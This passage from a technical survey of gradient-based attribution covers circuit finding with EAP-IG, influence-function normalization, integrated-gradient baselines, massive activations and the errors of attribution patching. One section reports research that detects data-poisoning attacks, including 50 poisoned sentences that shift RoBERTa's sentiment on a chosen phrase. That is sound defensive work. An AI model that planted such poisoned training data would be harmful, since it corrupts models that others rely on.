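| Random ranking | – | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | nothing | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| EAP-IG, activations | component outputs | 1.30 | 1.78 | 1.02 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | token embeddings | 1.56 | 2.19 | 1.20 |

The input version beat the plain method in all 11 combinations, while the activation version did worse in four, all of them multiple-choice or science questions. Most of the improvement in both versions comes from the task with the names, on which researchers had developed and tested many circuit methods. On the other tasks, the activation version adds only 0.08 to the plain score. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions perform alike on GPT-2 Small, and the scores here agree, at 1.82 and 1.85. On Gemma-2, however, the two versions scored 2.07 and 3.20 on the same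 task.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from repairing saturation. CPR measures how well the circuits work, and a better estimate of the removal effect doesn't guarantee a better circuit. For three combinations, the table also includes edge activation patching, which measures each edge's effect directly. The input version of EAP-IG scored lower than edge activation patching on GPT-2 with the names (1.85 against 2.30) but higher on both Qwen combinations (1.63 against 1.21, and 1.16 against 0.85). Since EAP-IG approximates what edge activation patching measures, part of its score on Qwen must come from something other than the accuracy of the approximation. One possible reason is that the blended prompts change many activations together, as the circuit test does, whereas edge activation patching changes one edge at a time. Edin and colleagues' own method, GIM, adjusts the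 backward pass to allow for components that act jointly, and it reaches 2.13.

CPR also gives little weight to small circuits. The benchmark computes the area with the trapezoidal rule, which weights each circuit in proportion to the gap between its neighbours in size. The circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges get 60% of the weight, while those with 1% and 2%, the range Hanna and colleagues were aiming for, get less than 3%. A random ranking gets about 0.25 because the rule also counts the full model, which is always perfectly faithful. A higher CPR is therefore mainly evidence about circuits too large for anyone to read through.

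Research on the choice of path has continued with *EAP-GP* (2025), which aims to reduce saturation in circuit finding. It starts from integrated gradients along a general path, of which the straight line is one case. The path is a reasonable place to look for improvement, since evenly spaced steps along a straight line can fall mostly where the function is flat.

In 2026, saturation is a standard reason for choosing EAP-IG. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the single-gradient score as unreliable wherever the clean gradient is near zero, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses EAP-IG to study why language models state too much confidence in their answers. But the name now covers more than one calculation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) interpolates between input embeddings, as Hanna and colleagues did, whereas *Wired for Overconfidence* interpolates the activation on each edge.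 Edin and colleagues' table shows an average gap of 0.26 between interpolating inputs and interpolating activations, so two studies that both report using EAP-IG may find different circuits simply because they interpolate different quantities.

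## Training examples ranked by the size of their loss

A training example can matter a great deal to a model and still have a gradient close to zero. In a simple classifier this follows from the chain rule. Logistic regression computes a raw output $a = w\cdot x$ from the input $x$ and turns it into a probability $p = \sigma(a)$ that the label $y$ is 1 rather than 0. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, and its gradient is

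$$\nabla_w L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,x.$$

The factor $p - y$, the predicted probability minus the label, is the residual. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the residual has size 0.01. If it gives the correct label 0.10, the residual has size 0.90. The dot product of this gradient with that of a test example $(x', y')$, whose predicted probability is $p'$, is

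$$(p - y)(p' - y')\,(x\cdot x').$$

The test example's residual is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the feature similarity $x\cdot x'$ times the training residual. If two training examples are equally similar to the test example, one whose correct label the model gives probability 0.10 scores 90 times as high as one whose correct label it gives 0.99.

Influence functions multiply the training gradient by the inverse Hessian, which leaves the residual as a factor. The residual is also a factor in deep networks, where it has one entry per class and the derivative of the outputs with respect to the parameters replaces $x$. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove that in models with one output, for losses such as cross-entropy and squared error, a lower loss always means a smaller derivative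 of the loss with respect to the output. With more classes there are exceptions. If a model gives 0.50 to the correct label and 0.50 to a single wrong one, the residual has length 0.71. If it gives the correct label 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong ones, the loss is higher but the residual has length 0.58.

### Well-learned examples at the bottom of the ranking

Hammoudeh and Lowd use the term "low-loss penalty" for the underrating of training examples that a model fits well, and they built an easy task to expose it. They trained small image classifiers to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros gave answers close to chance on handwritten digits, while networks trained with them classified every test zero as an airplane. The 150 zeros together therefore determined these predictions,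 so an influence method should rank them at the top.

On each of 30 networks, Hammoudeh and Lowd used four methods to score the training examples for a randomly chosen test image of a handwritten zero: influence functions, two versions of TracIn, and representer points, which use only the final layer. None of the four consistently ranked zeros among the five highest-scoring examples, and influence functions ranked frogs there. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the zeros' median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. The ratio of the two groups' gradient sizes followed their losses closely throughout training.

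TracIn did better than the methods that use only the final model, because it includes checkpoints from before the networks learned the zeros. But the version of TracIn with the better theoretical justification, which credits an example only for the steps that used it, did worse than the usual sum over checkpoints. Within the third pass alone through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two identical examples could get very different scores depending on when their batches were used in training.

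### Saturation in an example's weight

When only one training example supports a prediction, its low loss can give it a low influence score through saturation, in the same sense as in the previous section. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and gives the correct label the probability $\sigma(w)$. Only one training example affects $w$, and a small penalty on $w^2$ pulls it towards zero. At the end of training, $w$ is 4.6 and the probability is 0.99. Without the example, $w$ would be 0 and the probability 0.5, so the loss on an identical test example would rise from 0.01 to 0.69. The influence function predicts a rise of 0.008, about 1% of the true effect.

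The estimate is so poor because $w$ saturates as the example's weight in the training objective grows. If the example had only a tenth of its weight, $w$ would still be 2.75 and the probability would still be 0.94. Most of the change happens as the weight approaches zero.

The analogy no longer holds when the training set contains many similar examples. If the same model is trained on 150 copies of the example, deleting one lowers $w$ from 8.95 to 8.94. A score near zero is correct for a single deletion, although deleting all 150 would bring $w$ back to 0. The handwritten zeros probably resemble this case, since the model could learn much the same thing from the other 149 if any one were deleted. Each handwritten zero's score may be accurate while the ranking as a whole fails to show which examples the prediction came from.

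Saturation only hides effects, whereas the residual also raises the scores of badly fitted examples, and does so for every test example at once.

### The same outliers for unrelated predictions

A badly fitted example can reach the top of the list with very little similarity to the test example. If its similarity is 0.05 and its residual is 0.90, their product is 0.045. For a close match with a similarity of 0.90 and a residual of 0.01, the product is 0.009.

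In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often this happens. They used influence functions on a logistic regression model to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Many test images shared the same training image, so there were only 2,704 different ones, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of only 0.168. With a convolutional network on CIFAR10 photographs, there were 2,279 different training images, with an average probability of 0.431.

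A network that classifies surnames by language gives a more readable example. It correctly classifies "Vasyukov" as Russian. The training names with the highest influence on this prediction, such as Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, are all Russian names that the network misclassifies as Japanese. Their large residuals push the model towards "Russian", which helps with Russian names in general but explains little about why the network got "Vasyukov" right.

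### Dividing out the gradient's size

Barshan and colleagues derive their remedy by asking which training example changes the test loss most for a fixed amount of change to the model. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of training example $i$. Reweighting the example by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_i$. If this move may not be longer than $\delta$, then $\epsilon$ can be at most $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$, and the largest possible change in test loss is

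$$\delta\,\frac{\lvert g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i\rvert}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}.$$

Dropping the constant and the absolute value gives *θ-relative influence*. A second version, *ℓ-relative influence*, limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of how far the parameters move. Its denominator is the square root of the example's influence on itself.

An influence function projects the parameter change caused by a training example onto the test gradient. A large change can have a large projection even if it is nearly perpendicular to the test gradient, so an outlier that changes the parameters a lot gets a high score on many test examples. Relative influence uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so their lengths don't affect the score.

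Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalized influence replaces each gradient in an existing formula with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Gradient cosine does this too, but also leaves out the Hessian. All of these scores remove the residual's size, but they treat the curvature of the loss differently. In a two-parameter model, for instance, the Hessian might be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and the test gradient might be $(1, 0.1)$. Training example A has gradient $(1, 0)$. Training example B has gradient $(0, 1)$, which points in a direction that the training data hardly constrain.

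| Score | Formula | Example at 0.10 relative to one at 0.99 | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}g_i$ | 90 | 0.1 |
| Influence function | $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$ | 90 | 10 |
| Renormalized influence function | $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i/\lVert g_i\rVert$ | 1 | 10 |
| ℓ-relative influence | $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i/\sqrt{g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}$ | 1 | 1 |
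| θ-relative influence | $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i/\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient cosine | $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}g_i/(\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert)$ | 1 | 0.1 |

Gradient cosine and θ-relative influence agree here, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) explains when they agree in general. In practice, people add a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the Hessian's own entries, the inverse is close to $1/\lambda$ times the identity matrix, and θ-relative influence ranks the training examples in the same order as gradient cosine.

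Bacha and George also derive a score that divides by the *squared* length of the training gradient. It measures how much the test loss falls for a given fall in the training example's own loss. With equal features, the example at 0.99 would then score 90 times higher than the one at 0.10, the reverse of the dot product's ranking. How much to normalize therefore depends on what one wants to hold fixed.

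Summing over checkpoints partly corrects the problem without normalization. Suppose the probability of the correct label rises from 0.50 to 0.90 to 0.99 over three checkpoints for an easy training example and for a similar test example, while a hard training example stays at 0.10. With equal features and learning rates, the easy example scores $0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.260$, and the hard one scores $0.9\times(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01) = 0.549$. The hard example's score is therefore about twice the easy one's, compared with 90 times at the last checkpoint alone. Without the first checkpoint, it would be almost ten times.

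Hammoudeh and Lowd combine the two ideas in *gradient aggregated similarity* (GAS), which adds up the gradient cosines over the checkpoints:

$$\text{GAS}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i})}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_{t_i})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i})\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the test gradient's length doesn't affect the ranking in a single-checkpoint score, but it does in this sum over checkpoints, where those with high test loss would otherwise dominate.

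### Poisoned data and matching classes

On the frog and airplane task, normalization improved every method that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested. The five highest-scoring examples were now consistently handwritten zeros. Their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when the zeros rank at the top, and it rose by a factor of up to 25. GAS did best by a wide margin.

They then turned to four published attacks, in which someone adds a few training examples to make the model misclassify particular inputs. In a speech attack, a short burst of noise at the start of a recording makes the model classify the spoken digit as the next higher one. In a text attack, 50 poisoned sentences among more than 67,000 change the sentiment that RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, assigns to a chosen phrase. The other two attacks target image classifiers, with 150 doctored images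 among 10,000 and 50 among 25,000.

Given the targeted input, GAS found the poisoned examples almost perfectly in the speech and text attacks, and most of them in the image attacks. The unnormalized methods did much worse on the images, and those that use only the final model did especially badly on the text. In the speech data, many clean recordings had larger gradients than any of the poisoned ones, so ranking the recordings by gradient norm would have put clean ones first.

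A defender usually doesn't know which input an attacker has targeted, so Hammoudeh and Lowd look for test inputs with an unusual number of very influential training examples. For each test input, they measure how far its highest GAS scores lie above the median, relative to a measure of spread that outliers can't distort. For the most suspicious input, they remove the training examples with extreme scores and retrain, repeating this until the model stops making the attacker's prediction. In the best cases, they found all the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones.

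In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) instead tested whether the top-ranked example would make sense to a user. In their identical-class test, the highest-scoring training example must belong to the class that the model predicts for the test example, so a picture of a dog fails if the model predicts "cat". For the identical-subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a model to distinguish only those. The highest-scoring example must then come from the same original class as the test example, so a picture of a frog fails for a picture of a cat even if both are now in the same merged class.

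They used six datasets of images, text and tables, with logistic regression and neural networks. They trained each model ten times and drew 500 test examples each time. The figures below are the shares of test examples that passed the identical-class test and then the identical-subclass test, averaged over these experiments.

| | With inverse Hessian | Without Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.37 / 0.31 (influence function) | 0.70 / 0.40 |
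| Cosine | 0.78 / 0.66 (ℓ-relative influence) | 1.00 / 0.75 (gradient cosine) |

On the subclass test, normalization adds 0.35 with or without the Hessian, and dropping the Hessian adds 0.09 with or without normalization. Both changes also help on the class test. Gradient size is therefore a large part of the problem with influence functions, but not all of it.

Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures of the dot-product methods to a few training examples whose feature vectors have very large norms. Each method takes the dot product of the training and test examples' feature vectors, such as their gradients. A training example that matches the test example perfectly, with a norm of 1, scores 1, while one with a norm of 30 and a cosine of only 0.05 scores 1.5. On CIFAR10, few training images had very large norms, but nearly all the images ranked first by influence functions and gradient dot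 products did. The same few images ranked first for many test images, regardless of the test image's class.

Gradient cosine depends partly on labels, and the class test checks labels. This explains its near-perfect class score more simply than a good estimate of influence would. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine equals $\cos(r, r')\cos(x, x')$, where $r$ and $r'$ are the residual vectors of the two examples. A residual vector is negative at the correct class and positive or zero everywhere else. The residual cosine is therefore never negative for two examples with the same label, but it can be negative for examples with different labels. With three classes, for example, the residuals $(-0.1, 0.05, 0.05)$ and $(0.05, -0.1, 0.05)$ have a cosine of −0.5. On the subclass test, the residual cosine alone did no better than chance.

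With only two classes, the residual cosine is always 1 or −1. The gradient cosine is then the cosine between the two inputs, with a minus sign if the labels differ, and the learned weights affect it only through the test example's predicted label. In deep networks the weights also shape the features, and a separate check confirmed that gradient cosine's rankings change when the weights are random. Still, much of what gradient cosine measures is similarity between examples. A cosine between the activations of all hidden layers, which uses no gradients, scored 0.74 on the subclass test, almost the same as gradient cosine.

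Later work on images found the same pattern by inspecting the top-ranked training examples. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits after deliberately changing 20% of the labels. For a correctly labelled test 5, the three most helpful training images with normalization were 5s in similar handwriting. Without normalization, the five most helpful included a 3 mislabelled as a 5. For an ImageNet picture of strawberries, the top images without normalization tended to be cluttered scenes and oddly shaped berries, while those with normalization were more ordinary. Bacha and George compared the ten highest-scoring training images for one test photograph. Influence functions often returned atypical images that looked like outliers, whereas gradient cosine returned images that resembled the photograph. One photograph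 is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the measurements by Barshan and colleagues and by Hanawa and colleagues.

### Total and specific influence

Normalization also discards real information. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, so the example at 0.10 moves the model 90 times as far as an otherwise equal example at 0.99. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that large gradients have large effects, but object that the usual estimators depend almost entirely on gradient size.

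An unnormalized score estimates a training example's *total* influence, which is the removal effect, whereas a normalized score estimates its *specific* influence, which is the change in a prediction relative to how much the example changes the model overall. Normalized scores should therefore be worse at predicting the removal effect.

Barshan and colleagues checked this on 100 test images. For each image and each method, they deleted the training image that the method ranked as most helpful, then retrained their digit classifier from the same random seed.

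| Deleted example chosen by | Change in test loss | Distance the parameters moved | Total change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

(The last column is the square root of the sum of squared changes.) Compared with the examples chosen by influence functions, those chosen by relative influence had about 80% of the effect on the test image and about a tenth of the effect on everything else. The examples chosen by influence functions clearly had larger side effects, but with standard errors between 0.0023 and 0.0028 for the test loss, the experiment doesn't establish that they had a larger effect on the test image. Deleting the nearest neighbour in pixel space changed the test loss only about half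 as much, so relative influence wasn't just selecting images that looked similar.

Normalized scores can do better than unnormalized ones even when the test is to remove examples and retrain, if many examples are removed at once. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose CIFAR10 test images that their networks sometimes misclassified, removed the highest-scoring few percent of the training data, and retrained 20 networks on the rest. If a ranking is good, the retrained networks should misclassify the test image more often. Averaged over five pairs of classes, the normalized scores did at least as well as the originals at every percentage. Normalizing influence functions helped less as more data was removed, but GAS kept its lead over TracIn. The experiment had no poisoned examples, so the result doesn't depend on such examples being unusually easy to learn. Similar examples that the network fits well can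 matter a lot as a group, but unnormalized scores rank all of them low.

Finding labelling errors requires the gradient magnitude. A common method is to compute each example's influence on its own loss, called self-influence, and inspect the examples with the highest values. Gradient cosine would be useless for this because it would give every example a self-influence of 1. Schioppa and colleagues used self-influence to look for digits whose labels they had changed. They measured average precision, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and about 20 for a random one in this test. TracIn scored 94.0 with only the last checkpoint and 98.7 with ten checkpoints.

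This method suffers from the low-loss penalty if the network trains for too long. After 100 passes through the data instead of ten, without regularization to limit overfitting, the last checkpoint alone scored only 39.9, while using ten checkpoints still scored 72.1. Once a network has memorized the wrong labels, it no longer has large residuals on them, so only earlier checkpoints can be used to find them.

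Keeping examples with low self-influence also helps clean data, up to a point. Schioppa and colleagues scored 100 million noisy pairs of German and English sentences and trained a translation model on the 10% with the lowest self-influence. The model scored 30.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 17.8 for a model trained on all the pairs. Training on only the lowest 1% gave a score of 19.6. That 1% consisted mostly of clean but very short texts such as "Statistics Switzerland". Examples that are easy to fit have low self-influence, and some are easy to fit because they contain little to learn.

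Normalized scores suit users who want to know why a model made a particular prediction, and investigators who want to trace that prediction to a group of well-learned examples. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist with possibly faulty data may want to see both lists. The unnormalized influence function is still the right formula for estimating the effect of deleting one specific example, though it has the errors described above.

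### Normalization in language models

Much of the recent work on language models routinely normalizes gradients. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, compares the gradients of candidate examples with those of a target task and keeps the 5% that score highest. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS uses cosines so that the length of an answer doesn't affect the ranking through the gradient norm. *Influcoder* (2026) uses the same cosine so that examples with large gradients don't get too much weight. TrackStar combines normalization with a correction for curvature, as ℓ-relative influence does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) treats normalization as an adjustable setting, with 0 for the dot product and 1 for the cosine. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026)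 distinguishes raw gradients, gradients scaled to length 1, and gradients rescaled as the Adam optimizer does.

*CompassPlay* (2026) directly compares the cosine and the dot product of gradients as training rewards. It rewards one model, the proposer, for the direction in which its output moves another model, the solver. Two training runs differed only in which of the two measures the reward used. On tasks unlike the training tasks, the dot-product run led until about step 160 of 200 and then fell behind. Over the last 50 steps, the cosine run averaged 48.1% accuracy on these tasks and the dot-product run 45.2%. On tasks like those in training, the averages were 58.3% and 56.0%. Both runs used the same random seed, and one pair of runs can't show whether a gap of two or three points would recur. The comparison also concerns training rewards, so it doesn't show that cosines attribute a finished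 model's behaviour more accurately.

Dividing by the gradient norm removes only the effect of gradient length, so some training examples may still score highly on every output. A dot product can also be large because the training gradient points in nearly the same direction as the test gradient. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of models that generate music, notes that earlier work attributed examples that score highly on every output to their large gradient norms. But if the gradients of many outputs share a direction, a training example aligned with that direction will score highly on all of them, even under gradient cosine. The study separates the two causes by correlating each training example's overall score with the length of its gradient and with its alignment to the average output gradient.

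## High-norm inputs and outlier activations

In training-data attribution, the length of an example's gradient distorts the ranking. For inputs and components, the size of their own values distorts it, because the score multiplies the gradient by the difference between the value and its baseline. Suppose two pixels have the same gradient, 0.5, and brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. With a black baseline they score 0.45 and 0.05. With a white baseline they score −0.05 and −0.45, so the darker pixel now has the larger score in magnitude, although the classifier and the image are the same.

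### Dark pixels and long word vectors

Integrated gradients fixes saturation but still multiplies by the input, and for some networks it gives the same scores as gradient times input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a proof that the two methods coincide, given a zero baseline, if multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Networks of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero) behave this way if they have no constant terms. The gradient is then the same everywhere between the baseline and the input, so its average equals the gradient at the input.

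A black baseline can give dark objects too little attribution. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses random noise instead for photographs of skin lesions, because black is a strong sign of melanoma and a black baseline would give the lesion's pixels scores close to zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) presents heatmaps with a black baseline that mostly miss dark objects, but it also argues against noise. Both baselines are unlike the network's training data, so comparing real images with them may reveal little about those images.

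*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows the same failure on ImageNet photographs. Its remedy, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the dataset, so that no single brightness counts as unimportant by definition. Some pixels can still score zero because of their brightness. If the output is linear in a pixel, averaging over baselines gives the same score as using the average pixel value as the baseline, so a pixel of exactly that brightness scores zero.

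These demonstrations rely on comparing heatmaps by eye. Sarpong and Commey cite a quantitative study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But the methods differed in more than their baselines, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

In text, the feature is a word's embedding, and the usual baseline is a vector of zeros. If two embeddings have the same direction and gradient but one is three times as long, it scores three times as high. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, defends the zero vector on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. If so, length carries some information about a word's relevance in general, but it is weak evidence that the word mattered for a particular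 output.

A "zero" baseline is also ambiguous inside a network, where it can mean either a black image or activations of zero. These differ because a black image doesn't generally produce activations of zero. *Best of both worlds* (2021) applies integrated gradients at a hidden layer and takes its baselines from the network's activations on black, white, noisy, average and median images.

### Very large activations in transformers

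The choice matters more inside transformers because a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) describes these values, typically fewer than ten in a hidden representation. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they can reach thousands of times the typical size, sit at a single token position and stay largely the same whatever the text. They act as constant biases in attention, and removing them can make the model perform worse.

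Suppose such an activation is 1,000 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, with a gradient of 0.01. Suppose also that a neuron's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, with a gradient of 1. With a zero baseline, the score on the clean prompt is the activation times its gradient, which is 10 for the large activation and 2 for the neuron. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient by the difference between the prompts, which gives 0 for the large activation and 1.5 for the neuron.

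The difference is often exactly zero, because a left-to-right language model computes the activations at each position from the text up to that point. In Nanda's example, the two prompts are identical until the second mention of a name, so every activation before that name cancels, including any massive activation at the first token.

A counterfactual baseline thus removes the effect of an activation's constant size, but an activation that is essential to the model on both prompts can also score zero, as a black pixel does against a black image. Nanda regards this as an advantage because it keeps computations shared by both prompts out of the results, such as recognizing that the text is English and that the next word should be a name. Studying those computations requires a different pair of prompts, such as one in which the corrupted text is unrelated.

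It also does not remove variation in a large activation. A 1% change in an activation of 1,000 is 10, which is far larger than any change in the neuron above. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that one dimension of the residual stream held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than 1.4% in OLMo-3. These shares come from positions that carry the text of a request. The outlier was absent at the control token where Llama determines whether to refuse.

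Differences in position may also cause problems. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models for audio and video can develop massive activations in the middle of the input, at tokens with little meaning. If these activations occur at different positions in two inputs, the difference between the runs could be the full 1,000. This prediction about attribution patching follows from the formula.

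A zero baseline can also *understate* the effect of a massive activation. For example, a position might have 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the others about 1. The normalization before the next layer divides each entry by their root mean square, which is 15.7. Setting the large entry to zero would reduce the root mean square to about 1, so the others would enter the next layer almost 16 times as large. Extrapolating from the gradient at 1,000 gives only a doubling. The score may therefore be far off even as an estimate of the effect of deletion.

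Reblitz-Richardson shows that such outliers distort a related measurement, the projection of one direction in activation space onto others. The test compares a direction of interest with random directions that have the same covariance as the model's activations. In Qwen, the outlier dominates this covariance, and the 95th percentile of the random projections was 0.92 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. Almost any direction in Qwen would therefore have looked typical. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama.

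That remedy doesn't carry over to gradient scores. If a standardized activation is $u = (a - \mu)/\sigma$, a change of $\Delta$ in $a$ is a change of $\Delta/\sigma$ in $u$, while the gradient with respect to $u$ is $\sigma$ times the gradient with respect to $a$. The product is the same as before:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\cdot\left(\sigma\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right) = \Delta\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

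Standardizing the activation changes its score only if the baseline also moves to $u = 0$, the activation's mean. If the large activation has a mean of 998, its score then falls from 10 to 0.02. Dividing the score by the activation's norm would change the ranking, as it does for training examples, but the result would no longer estimate the effect of a patch.

The evidence on massive activations and gradient attribution is therefore mostly indirect. Reblitz-Richardson's tests come from a single research programme and concern projections. A more direct test may now be possible, since *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers because its developers used a different optimizer. Comparing attribution errors in such a model with those in an ordinary one would show how much the outliers contribute to the errors.

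### Patches too large for the linear estimate

Counterfactual prompts make most differences smaller, but patching a whole residual-stream vector is still a large change because it replaces everything earlier layers have added at that position. Nanda's estimates on GPT-2 Small were poor for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer, but good for the other layers' outputs and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns.

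Nanda's explanation for the first MLP layer is that, in GPT-2 Small, it works largely as an extension of the word embeddings. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and the model has no reason to behave smoothly between two of them.

The failure in the residual stream was more surprising. Nanda had expected estimates near the last layer to be almost perfect, since little computation remains between that point and the output. Nanda attributes the failure to LayerNorm. Normalizing a vector discards its length, so the derivative is zero along the vector's own direction.

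For example, suppose the corrupted residual stream is $(10, 0)$ and the clean one is $(0, 10)$. The next step scales the vector to length 1, and the metric is the second entry minus the first. Patching moves the metric from −1 to 1, a change of 2. At $(10, 0)$, the derivative with respect to the first entry is zero, because a small change to that entry only changes the vector's length, which the scaling removes. The derivative with respect to the second entry is 0.1. The gradient estimate is therefore $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, half of the true effect. If a single head adds 1 to the second entry instead, the true change is 0.1045 and the estimate is 0.1, an error of about 4%. Whether a patch is large therefore depends on the length of the rest of the residual stream.

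Nanda suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant, which would give exactly 2 here because both vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues expected this to help with residual-stream patches but left testing it to future work.

But LayerNorm can't be the whole explanation, since the estimates were no better in the GPT-2 without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* also measured the error from holding LayerNorm's scaling factor constant in a simpler case, the direct effect of deleting one head's output just before the final LayerNorm. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the version without LayerNorm. Holding the scale fixed can therefore cause substantial error when a deletion changes the length of the vector.

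*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of the prompts with names, using eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma-2 families. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006. The paper's method, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, reached a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching. It outperformed attribution patching in all eight models, most of all on MLP outputs and the residual stream. But it changes the backward pass through LayerNorm, attention and the MLP nonlinearities at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused attribution patching's errors.

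A correlation near zero also seems to conflict with Nanda's good results for most MLP layers. The models differ in size, and one or two extreme errors can bring a correlation close to zero. If attribution is as inaccurate for the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Large as it is in GPT-2 Small, that layer could account for much of the discrepancy.

Attribution patching doesn't always fail on coarse patches. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared the two methods layer by layer in a second robot model, GR00T N1.7, and found a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, where the correlation was near zero, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instructions, but the measured effect was negative. For other changes, it tracked the measured effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly understated them in later ones. Nanda had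 expected better estimates towards the end of the network.

### Smaller steps and direct measurement

A local approximation is more accurate when a patch is split into smaller steps. With second-order corrections, the remaining error in each step grows with the cube of the step's length. Splitting a patch into $K$ equal steps makes each error $K^3$ times smaller but adds up $K$ of them, so the total error falls by a factor of $K^2$, or 25 for five steps.

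Zhang and Wang tested this on single components. The figures below are average errors for the five components with the largest measured effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | One gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Ten averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
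| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

For Pythia-410M on the task with the names, the error jumps to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the second-order correction overshoots, and taking five smaller steps brings the error below its starting point. In a separate check on Pythia-1B, the correction removed only 12% of the error in a run with unusually large patches, compared with roughly 78–90% in most other runs.

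The error on the factual prompts is harder to explain. Averaging gradients along one component's patch should reproduce the patch's measured effect if the steps are small enough. But on Pythia-410M, the two multi-step methods nearly agree with each other, and both still differ from the measured effects by more than 60%. This suggests that most of the remaining error comes from something other than the size of the patch.

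Correcting every component's estimate takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only about a third of those had errors that large. In one GPT-2 example, the head with the seventh-largest effect ranked 27th under attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

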